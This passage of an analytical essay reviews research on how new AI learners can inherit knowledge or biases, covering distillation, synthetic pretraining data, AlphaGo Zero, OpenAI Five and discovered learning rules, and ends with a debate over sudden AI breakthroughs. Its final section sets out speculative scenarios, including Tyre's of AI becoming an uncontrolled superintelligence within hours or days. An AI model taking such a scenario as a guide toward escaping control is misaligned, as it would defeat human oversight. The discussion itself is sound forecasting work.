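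A developer with a new learning rule might not be able to use the method. To adjust the starting weights, the program has to trace how a small change in them would affect everything the copy went on to learn, which it can do because the copy learns by gradient descent. Any learner that accepts strings could instead train on all 25,000 languages in the ordinary way, but this worked substantially worse when McCoy and Griffiths tried it.

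### A prior or a head start

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network in the original study never acquired a prior. A Bayesian prior penalizes complicated rules throughout learning, whereas good starting weights only put the network near a good solution, and further training can move it away.

McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes over the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the network fitted the training examples more and more closely, but its loss on other strings tended to rise. They report some overfitting in all 56 languages, though it was hard to see in languages where most test strings had already appeared in training.

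Well and colleagues also criticise the original score because it considers only the 25 most common strings in a language. One test language consists of As followed by an equal number of Bs. Short strings are so common in it that a network can get a perfect score without learning to count. They therefore checked whether the network could tell when each string should end, for up to 1,000 As.

| Training strings | Most As in a training string | Original score (1 is perfect) | Most As handled correctly |
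|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The Bayesian program finds the exact rule, so it would be right for any number of As. The network goes wrong somewhere around 40 or 50, and more data doesn't help. Still, it saw at most four As in its ten training strings and handled 51, so the preparation must have given it something that generalises, which seems to be an imprecise counter.

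Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the preparation. The network did about as well when they prepared it on mostly complex languages, which should have made it worse if it had absorbed a preference for simple rules. Preparing it on a single language could help as much as using 5,000, if that language required a useful mechanism such as counting. The benefit disappeared when they used a similar type of network that can't count in the same way.

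For fast learning, a useful mechanism may be as good as a prior, and it may be easier to pass on because one well-chosen task can be enough. But the student's network has to be able to carry out the mechanism. McCoy and Griffiths found the same limit with transformers, which benefited less than the older recurrent network they used for their main results.

A separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English. This seems right for the full-size experiment, where the half-percent gain is far too small to explain how children learn language from so little data. The ten-fold saving holds only for artificial languages much like those the network had already been trained on.

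### Cellular automata before text

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, each following a rule that depends on its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million to 3 billion weights to predict how such grids develop before training them on any text. To predict well, a model presumably has to work out the rule from the earlier steps.

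The first stage used only 164 million tokens. It lowered the models' perplexity on text by up to 6% and let them reach a given perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Lee and colleagues gave each model the amount of text that makes best use of its training compute, usually about 20 tokens per weight. For the smallest model that is 8 billion tokens, so the automata added about 2% to its training tokens. If the largest speedup applied to that model, it would have needed only 5 billion tokens of text to reach the same perplexity.

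Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text, ten times as much data. This is surprising because the models' later training was also on natural text. Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary text mixes knowledge with reasoning. A grid contains nothing worth memorising, so a model may have to learn general ways of finding patterns.

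Their ablation, which tested parts of the model separately to see what each contributed, found the benefit in the attention layers. This would make sense if the feed-forward networks store most of a model's facts, since data from automata contains no facts to store. A student with no attention layers could still train on the grids, but nobody knows which of its parts, if any, would benefit.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, had already studied training transformers on artificial languages before natural language. They proposed that, for this to help, the artificial language should have the same kinds of dependencies between words as natural language and should be within the computational limits of the student's architecture. The second condition agrees with what Goodale and colleagues found for counting. A curriculum that gives a transformer a useful bias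 may therefore not help a very different learner, even though both can be trained on it.

### Facts and biases

Data from invented languages and automata can teach a model a general bias, for example toward hidden rules or nested structure, and a short program can generate as much of this data as anyone wants. It cannot teach facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France, because a model can learn those only from data that contains them.

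A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities learns the teacher's knowledge and mistakes along with its biases about how to generalise. A developer who wants to pass on only the biases has to construct data that leaves the facts out, and in these experiments people designed that data by hand. None of the experiments used a pretrained language model as the source of the bias. They show that data can carry a bias into a new network, but not that today's language models contain the biases people are born with, or that anyone could extract them.

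The gains are also small compared with the gap that priors are supposed to explain. Learning 1.6 times as fast would only cut GPT-3's training data from a hundred lifetimes of reading to about sixty.

### New documents from a fixed corpus

In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Zitong Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked on getting more out of a limited supply of factual text. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how the words within a document relate to each other, but not how one document relates to another. For example, a corpus may contain a research paper and a program that implements it, but ordinary training makes little use of the connection.

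*Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Yang's Stanford dissertation, describes a method that first trains a model to write a document given a related one from the same corpus. The method then uses this model to generate many new documents, and trains a language model on these and the originals together. All of the knowledge comes from the original corpus, and Yang stresses that the method doesn't rely on distillation from any ready-made, instruction-tuned model.

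The group trained models with 3 billion weights from scratch on up to a trillion tokens and compared three ways of using the same compute. One model trained repeatedly on the original documents, another trained on a mix of those and synthetic documents, and a third had access to 20 times as much unique real text. Adding synthetic documents worked better than repetition alone and recovered up to about 60% of the advantage from the extra real text.

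Yang and colleagues found that the generator picks out a central idea from the original document and writes something new around it, rather than just paraphrasing. The new documents add no facts, but they show the student the same facts in more contexts. The varied training tasks that helped diffusion models reuse their data may work for a similar reason.

This method might suit a new algorithm because the student needs only text from the generator. But an algorithm that learns a lot from each document might gain less from rewritten versions. The experiment measured the benefit for a transformer trained by gradient descent, a kind of learner that seems to need many examples.

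### The teacher's ceiling

A common objection to all such training is that a student trained only on its teacher's outputs can't learn anything the teacher doesn't know, and will copy its errors. The formula from Busbridge and colleagues supports this for distillation, since even a student of unlimited size with unlimited data only matches the teacher's loss. They also cite earlier findings that students can amplify a teacher's small errors and exaggerate its confidence.

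Yet in some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student beat its teacher. This happened when the student was larger and had a moderate amount of data. With more data, its loss rose again towards the teacher's. They don't explain why. Perhaps the student learns the teacher's broad patterns before its particular mistakes. Whatever the reason, a developer who stopped distillation at the right time would have a student better than its teacher, and could then continue training it on real text.

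The results from Yang and colleagues also count against a strict ceiling on ability, because a model improved by training on documents derived from its own corpus, without a stronger teacher. They are still compatible with a ceiling on facts, since rewriting a corpus can make its information easier to learn but can't reliably add information about the world that the corpus lacks. The remaining 40% or more of the advantage may partly reflect facts that only the extra real text contained.

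The objection that a teacher limits what its student can learn is weakest when the data teaches only a bias. Lee and colleagues first trained models on data from automata, which don't produce English, and those models then learned English faster. McCoy and Griffiths gave a network a bias similar to that of the Bayesian program, and the network could handle the corpus of parents' speech that the program couldn't. In both cases, the student learned English from real English, so the first stage affected how it learned but didn't limit what it could learn.

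A ceiling therefore matters most for a student that gets data only from its teacher. Sutton and Javed also worry about this situation when they call synthetic data a mistake. A learner that starts with a teacher and continues with real experience would avoid most of the problem. It might keep some inherited errors, but Well and colleagues found that the influence of good starting weights fades as training goes on, and the influence of bad ones may fade too.

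## Game-playing agents: inheriting skill, starting afresh and searching for the learning rule

Researchers can use games to test directly what a learner gains from a teacher, by having the old and new systems play each other and counting the wins. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2022, and the systems use reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards. In two cases, a system that had started from random weights easily beat a similar system that had inherited its early skill.

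### Human games and random play

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. Its policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, first learned to imitate strong players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from online games. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, using the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second to judge the resulting positions.

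Learning from human games took a lot of computation. In *Paper discussion*, a thread on a Go players' forum, one post puts the imitation stage of the first published version of AlphaGo at 150 chip-weeks. Another quotes DeepMind's figure for the policy network's self-play, 50 chips for one day, or about seven chip-weeks.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, skipped the imitation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that starts from random weights. It takes in the board and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

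Q + c · P · √M / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average estimate for the positions the move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the simulations have tried it, M is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and M is 16. The first move has P = 0.6, N = 15 and Q = 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.25. The second has P = 0.3, N = 1 and Q = 0, so it scores 0 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.6, and the program tries it next. Because the search keeps returning to moves it has rarely tried, it usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.

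The share of tries that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. The network learns by reducing

L = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. The result z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The second term has the same form as the distillation loss, with the search as teacher. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned from a slower, more careful version of itself. A fixed teacher might have limited it, but this one improved whenever the network did.

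### From beginner to champion

AlphaGo Zero passed through the whole range of human skill in about a day and a half.

| Training time | Level of play |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Grabs stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Shows the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory |
| Under 24 hours | Beats a network of the same design trained on human moves |
| 36 hours | Overtakes the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
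| 72 hours | Beats that version 100–0 |

The speed of AlphaGo Zero's learning surprised people. *Alpha Go Zero comments*, a forum post from the time, records a guess that learning from scratch would take from three months to years. But Silver and colleagues report smooth progress throughout training, so anyone watching the games would have seen steady improvement.

The short training time also depended on a lot of hardware. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. With perhaps 200 moves a game, a single copy would have needed about 12 years, so DeepMind must have run some 1,500 games at once. A person who played ten games a day for forty years would play only 146,000. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed a lot of experience, even though Go is a popular analogy for the sudden arrival of future AI.

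AlphaGo Zero had a better network than the version that beat Lee Sedol, so its 100–0 result can't be credited to the random start alone. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same games, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, still attribute most of the improvement to the new algorithm.

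AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, and according to Discover magazine, it passed Master after 21 days. AlphaGo Zero finished with a rating of 5,185 to Master's 4,858 and won their match 89–11. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and fast simulated games, and AlphaGo Zero used neither.

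Still, learning from human moves gave little lasting advantage. The network that learned only from them was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. It also learned things in a different order. People learn about ladders, a simple chasing pattern, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

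Later programs also succeeded from a random start. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two more games and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, then used better methods, with no inherited skill, to cut the computation about fifty-fold. Wu's program, KataGo, took 19 days on fewer than 30 chips to surpass a program that had used thousands of chips for two weeks.

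All of these programs had the exact rules, a clear win or loss to learn from, and as much practice as they could use. A learner in the physical world has none of these advantages. Inherited knowledge should be worth more there, because it replaces experience that is slow or expensive to collect.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The second pair played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, makes about 20,000 decisions in a match, which lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI trained it through self-play from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network, the rewards and the parts of the game it could handle, and the game's publisher changed the rules.

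Starting again after every change would have taken too long. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they carried the weights over instead, in a process they call surgery. Where possible, the new network had to behave exactly like the old one at first:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

where π is the old network's choice of actions and π̂ the new one's. For example, if a unit computes 2a + 3b and the engineers add an input c, the unit can start as 2a + 3b + 0c. Nothing changes until training finds a use for c. When an exact match was impossible, they settled for an approximate one. They performed more than twenty surgeries, one of them to adapt to a new version of the game eight days before the most important match.

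OpenAI Five won that match 2–0 against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019. It also won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though opponents abandoned many of them. All its games were limited to 17 of the 117 characters.

Berner and colleagues then trained a new network, Rerun, from random weights with the final design and game version. Converted to FLOP, the two totals are:

OpenAI Five: 770 petaFLOP/s-days = 6.7 × 10²² FLOP

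Rerun: 150 petaFLOP/s-days = 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

Rerun used a fifth of the compute that OpenAI Five did and won over 98% of its games against the final version. It was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. They say training took two months, but the dates they give, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are less than four weeks apart.

OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower standard, so its inherited weights may have held it back. Long training can leave a network less able to learn, and OpenAI Five may have kept habits that suited earlier versions of the game. But Rerun also had settled rules and well-chosen training settings from the start, while OpenAI Five had spent months on designs that the engineers later abandoned. To separate these causes, someone would have to give a copy of OpenAI Five the same further training as Rerun, in the same final environment.

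Surgery was still useful, because without it OpenAI might never have reached the final design. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty fresh starts would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though in practice they would probably have made fewer changes. Twenty runs with Rerun's compute would have used 3,000 petaFLOP/s-days, about four times as much as OpenAI Five. Inheriting weights during development and discarding them at the end was the most compute-efficient way to get the strongest player.

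That plan would be harder to follow with a language model. Rerun used a fifth of the compute of the project it replaced, but repeating Qwen3-8B's pretraining would take more than two hundred times as much compute as the Priming conversion. Throwing away the old weights would be practical only if the new algorithm needed much less compute to learn than today's methods.

### Learning from an old agent and then leaving it

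Both fresh starts discarded everything the older system had learned. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the early advantage without the later limit. They wanted a student that could differ from its teacher in architecture and learning algorithm, and that would stop depending on the teacher during training.

Their students learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting slightly less. The basic loss compares this estimate with what happens next:

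L(reward) = (Q(s, a) − [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)])²

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is the discount. Suppose the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next situation is 6 and γ is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94, and the loss is (6.94 − 5)², or about 3.76. Training moves the estimate up towards the target.

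The teacher supplies probabilities for actions, not estimates of reward. To compare the two, the researchers put the student's estimates through a softmax, which gives probabilities π, and add a distillation term:

L = L(reward) + λ · [−Σ π_T(a|s) ln π(a|s)]

where π_T stands for the teacher's probabilities. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, but the loss needs it to reward agreement with the teacher.) The student first trains on recorded games by the teacher. It then plays for itself, and the teacher supplies its own choice of action in the situations the student gets into. Meanwhile, λ shrinks to zero. Agarwal and colleagues call this method QDagger.

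The QDagger experiment used ten Atari games. The teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN) trained on 400 million frames of play over seven days. The student, also a DQN, trained on only 10 million frames and had the teacher's help for the first 6 million. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, a DQN trained on 10 million frames without a teacher scored about 0.39. The QDagger student scored above 1 and beat the teacher in 75% of runs.

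Five other ways of using the teacher did not match it in this test. Some students did well until the teacher's influence ended and then got much worse. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that imitation had distorted the students' estimates. Copying a teacher can raise Q for the action the teacher would choose without making Q an accurate prediction of reward, and a student without a teacher must choose actions using those predictions alone.

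The method also worked when the student's design differed from the teacher's. A student with a much larger network and a newer algorithm, Rainbow, overtook its DQN teacher within 5 million frames. After 50 million frames, it was about as good as the same design trained from scratch for 100 million, so the inherited skill roughly halved the training, not counting the teacher's. In a harder task, making a simulated humanoid run, the advantage disappeared after about 10 million steps, and agents with and without inherited skill ended up equally good.

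Inheritance succeeded most clearly in a task where a simulated balloon must steer by choosing its altitude. The teacher had trained for 40 days on a large distributed system, and none of the new agents could match it when trained from scratch for 10 to 12 hours. With the teacher's help, one new design matched it and another did better. Continuing to train the teacher's own weights worked best, perhaps because the teacher had trained on a wider region than the new agents did.

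Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether phasing out the teacher mattered. A Rainbow student that only imitated its DQN teacher became about as good as the teacher. One that learned from rewards but kept λ constant did better and then stopped improving, while the student whose λ fell to zero kept improving. This supports Busbridge and colleagues' suggestion to start with distillation and then switch to ordinary training, at least in games, where a student can collect its own rewards.

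They also found that an agent called DrQ learned faster than Rainbow from scratch when data was limited, but Rainbow did better with a teacher. Rainbow also did better in long training from scratch. A teacher may remove the early difficulties that an efficient learner is good at overcoming, so a new algorithm that learns efficiently from scratch may lose its advantage when given a teacher.

### Searching for the rule

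In all these cases, people wrote the learning rule. Oh et al. (2025), at Google DeepMind, published a method in *Nature* that finds one automatically. The rule, called DiscoRL, is a neural network (the meta-network) that replaces the formula an agent would otherwise use to learn from its rewards.

The search begins with a random meta-network and many agents, each playing its own game. It repeats four steps:

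1. The agents play, choosing actions and making predictions. Some of these predictions have no fixed meaning, so the search can decide what is useful to predict.
2. The meta-network takes in the actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for what each agent should have output.
3. Gradient descent moves the agents' outputs towards these targets.
4. The program measures how well the updated agents play and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made them play better.

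In simplified form, the fourth step is

η′ = η + α∇J(θ′(η))

where η stands for the meta-network's weights, θ′ for an agent's weights after learning, J for the reward it then earns and α for the step size. McCoy and Griffiths used the same idea to find good starting weights for learning languages. Here the agents' starting weights are random, and the search improves the rule.

Oh and colleagues ran the search on 57 Atari games and got a rule called Disco57. It also worked on two collections of games that the search hadn't used, one with randomly generated levels and one set in three-dimensional worlds. They then added these collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. Searching on more games produced better rules, and the rules could train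 agents that had more weights and used more data than any in the search. Some of the invented predictions anticipated large rewards, or how undecided the agent would soon be.

DiscoRL gives a new agent a way of learning but no knowledge of any game, which is almost the opposite of what the language model conversions passed on. But the rule is less new than "discovered" suggests, because it only sets the targets, and gradient descent still changes the agents' weights to meet them.

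Other researchers' tests of how well the rule transfers have had more mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents with Disco103 and compared them with DQN. Gaspard also ran a much smaller search for a new rule, using 16 artificial games whose behaviour and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives average scores on human-designed games after 4 million training steps.

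| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six. Gaspard's agents were small and, in the Atari games, received the console's memory instead of images. They also trained for far less time than the agents in DeepMind's tests, so the rule might do better under its usual conditions. Even so, DQN is an old algorithm, and a rule that was better everywhere should have beaten it more often.

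Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tried Disco103 in cooperative games, where an agent's partner is also learning. In a navigation task, agents using Disco103 trailed those using a standard method after 131,000 steps but led after a million. In Overcooked, a kitchen game, agents using Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against 2.99 for the standard method, but the standard method did better with the partners it had trained with. The rule can therefore be useful well outside the games used to discover it, but its advantage depends on the task and the length of training.

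### How much search a new rule needs

Gaspard reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. Each chip has two cores and can perform at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which gives an upper limit of

1,024 × (1.2 × 10¹⁴) × 216,000 = 2.7 × 10²² FLOP

This is about a sixtieth of the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-8B, and far less than Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ for evolution. One reason the search needed so much less than evolution is that the meta-gradient shows how to improve the rule, while natural selection acts on random changes. The search also had much less to find, because people had already supplied the neural networks, gradient descent, the games and the form of the rule. The total leaves out their failed attempts and earlier work such as *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020).

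Gaspard's smaller search took 616 hours of chip time and 225 million steps of play, compared with about 34 billion steps for Disco57. The resulting rule beat the untrained one on all 26 test games (20 of them artificial) but was worse than DQN on nearly all of them. It is unclear whether a longer search would have found a rule as good as DQN or whether the artificial games were too alike. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the different ways of running such searches, so it is also uncertain which way needs the least compute.

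A rule that lets agents learn as efficiently as a person could take far more compute to find, because each trial must be long enough to show whether the rule is good. If each trial took a human lifetime's computation, 10²⁴ FLOP by Cotra's estimate, a thousand trials would take 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly six hundred times the pretraining compute of Qwen3-8B. Shorter trials might be enough, since DiscoRL's rules also worked for agents that trained on more data than those in the search. But short trials could favour rules that make agents learn quickly at first and then stop improving.

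Starting each agent from pretrained weights might shorten the trials, because the agent would need less time to reach the stage at which good and bad rules differ. None of these experiments tried this. But the search might then settle on a rule that works only from those weights, so its designers would have to train some agents from scratch to check.

The brain's learning rule may be simple but hard to find. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that the cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random values, and notes that researchers have not found it despite decades of work and billions of dollars. If the missing piece is an idea, a larger search over variations of today's methods might never produce it.

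Existing models can also help to find new learning algorithms. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind did this for games with hidden information, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and improve the best ones. One of the algorithms it found was a variant of regret minimisation, a method that favours actions the player would have done better to choose earlier. The new algorithms beat the best existing ones, though they belong to known families and apply to a narrow class of games. The language models' knowledge goes into designing the learner, so it can help even if the new algorithm does not use their weights.

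## Would an inherited start make the breakthrough more sudden?

One of the most sudden AI breakthroughs anyone has forecast would not build on existing models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Steven Byrnes predicted that someone will find a brain-like learning algorithm that starts from random values and reaches human level on about one gaming chip. Once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to take 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over two calendar years or less, to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. At the low end, the AI could first do something impressive and become superintelligent in the same week, during a single training run.

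Byrnes expects a complete training run, from random values to adult level, to take a couple of weeks. If he is right, an inherited start that skipped nine-tenths of the run would save less than two weeks. Inherited knowledge would shorten the process noticeably only if learning from scratch were slow or expensive. It could also change how early people notice the new algorithm, which might make the breakthrough less sudden.

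### Why Byrnes expects a jump

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design. Someone who understood that core could build a system that can learn any job, as people do, instead of engineering each skill separately.

He also expects the new algorithm to look useless until it is nearly finished. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like learner would have to work its way up to human understanding, and it would attract little money or attention until it did something that language models can't. By then, its developers would have solved most of the problems. Byrnes compares this to the development of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to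 the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better than any human.

He argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If developers did get stuck on details, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

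The prediction that the algorithm will look useless until late in its development depends on it starting with no knowledge. A learner that began with a language model's knowledge might do something useful while its learning algorithm was still poor. Its developers would then have a weak but visible version to sell, study and improve.

### Weak versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues roughly that before anyone has a complete version of the new algorithm, someone will have a worse one, which developers may combine with language models. The new algorithm would then speed up the existing trend in AI progress. Greenblatt also expects new methods to work first on very large clusters, because early versions waste computation. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system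 that automates large parts of AI research.

He doubts that a simple core means quick development. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, he says, but they still took many years of research. He also names computational efficiency as a bottleneck of the kind Byrnes asked for. An early version might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while.

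Results from Go give a rough idea of how much compute it takes to go from skilled to superhuman play. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations of human ability for less than three times the compute. Progress seems to have been slower across separate runs, so he estimates a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute.

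For AI in general, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. At that rate, covering the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. A company that had tested the algorithm on a few chips could increase its compute 300-fold in one step by switching to a large cluster, but not 40,000-fold.

Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas a language model trained on Bob's words learns to produce them in the same context. Byrnes thinks Alice would understand less if a module in her brain made her repeat Bob. He agrees that predicting what Bob would say helps, but he doesn't count that as imitation. A mixed system that turned out no better than a language model wouldn't be evidence against his forecast,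 which covers only the period after a system does things that language models can't.

Greenblatt replied that language models trained on huge amounts of other people's code get better at all kinds of other tasks, so their imitation is more than repetition. His argument only requires that developers have some way to use human data. The Atari experiments described earlier partly support both sides. Some students got worse once their teacher's influence ended, but those trained by the most successful method surpassed their teachers.

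They also disagreed about what Go shows. Byrnes compared today's language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports a slower forecast. It implies that language models will automate much human work first, and that the new paradigm will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people.

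Greenblatt gave these rough probabilities in 2025:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has powerful AI | 3% |
| A sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
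| Such a jump at any time before extreme superintelligence | 20% |
| Language models, with additions such as reinforcement learning, turn out to be the main route to general AI, if it arrives before 2035 | 65% |

He gave the 3% on the assumption that other groups aren't deliberately holding back, and said he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. He therefore considers a large jump several times as likely as Byrnes's full scenario. An inherited start mainly affects these larger probabilities, since the team in the first row would hardly need one.

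### What evolution's path implies

Another critic of Byrnes argued that the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that were each useful without the later ones, because natural selection improves a brain through small changes and mostly keeps the ones that help at the time. If there are twenty such innovations, engineers will probably find a few, build something with them and then spend years finding the rest. A system with only some of them might be generally intelligent but absurdly expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person.

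The argument has gaps. One of the twenty innovations could provide most of the benefit. Engineers also don't have to find the innovations in the order evolution did. Steam engines developed from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. And perhaps a rat's brain already contains all the important ideas, and reaching human intelligence from there mostly required a bigger brain and enough oxygen to supply it.

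Byrnes replied that half a brain-like algorithm might be useful to an animal and still be worse than a language model at everything it does. This reply is strong if the learner starts from random values. It is weaker if the learner inherits a language model's knowledge, because such a learner might beat ordinary language models at something with only five of the twenty innovations, and people would notice.

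### Starting with everything language models know

Eli Tyre argues the opposite, that existing models would make the breakthrough more abrupt. Tyre describes two possibilities. Developers may already have every idea they need, in which case AI will improve fairly continuously, though perhaps very fast. Or language models may lack something essential, such as a way to keep learning and revising their concepts after deployment.

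If an ingredient is missing, the first system to have it will probably also have everything else that developers learned to build in the past decade. It would have far broader knowledge than any person, in effect a superhuman working memory, and superhuman speed. Even if it were primitive for its kind, it might be the most capable mind on Earth, and it might know what it was and what it could do from the moment it started running. Tyre thinks the world could then go from narrow but useful AI tools to an uncontrolled superintelligence within hours or days.

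This depends on whether the knowledge survives the change. It survived when engineers replaced a transformer's layers or its training objective, but nobody has tested it with a new learning rule. Tyre's argument also assumes that the missing ingredient does little until it works well. One respondent to Tyre cited reasoning models, arguably the biggest public breakthrough of the preceding year and a half. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released o1, its first such model, and progress afterwards looked continuous. The respondent gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough would take AI from a much lower level to very powerful within a month or so, and about a 40% chance that very powerful AI would arrive while a method less than a year old was making progress substantially faster.

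Tyre and Greenblatt both assume that developers can combine the new ingredient with language models, but they disagree about whether a poor version of it would be useful. A poor version of learning after deployment probably would be. A model that remembered a tenth of what its users taught it would be annoying but still better than one that remembered nothing, and companies would sell it. But usefulness can jump even when ability improves smoothly. An AI saves people limited time while they have to check all of its output, and most of the work they still have to do disappears once they can stop checking.

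An inherited start would also leave developers less of the learning process to observe. AlphaGo Zero's developers could test it at every level from beginner to champion. A system that started with a language model's knowledge could skip many of those levels. The final jump in capability might be no bigger, but developers would have less time to anticipate it.

Even without inheritance, a breakthrough could come suddenly within a single training run. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very large corrections at each step. Such a network would perform badly until almost the end of training and then generalise much as people do. It probably couldn't start from an existing model's weights, because large corrections destroy inherited knowledge, as Dream 7B's developers found. The proposal is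 untested, and the test Gwern suggests would need a model with trillions of weights, which most small teams couldn't train.

### Whether efficient learning is cheap

Byrnes forecasts an algorithm that is both sample-efficient, meaning it needs few examples, and compute-efficient, meaning it needs few calculations. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) argues that making a learner more sample-efficient usually makes it less compute-efficient. It attributes most of the human advantage in sample efficiency to prior knowledge, practice in imagination and the size of the brain. If the essay is right, a machine that learned from as little data as a person does would need more computation than today's models, and its training would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer chip could handle.

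One of its examples is EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game, plans inside that model and reuses old experience to learn more. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. But on nine others, mostly games with rare rewards or a lot to explore, every program in the comparison scored below the human.

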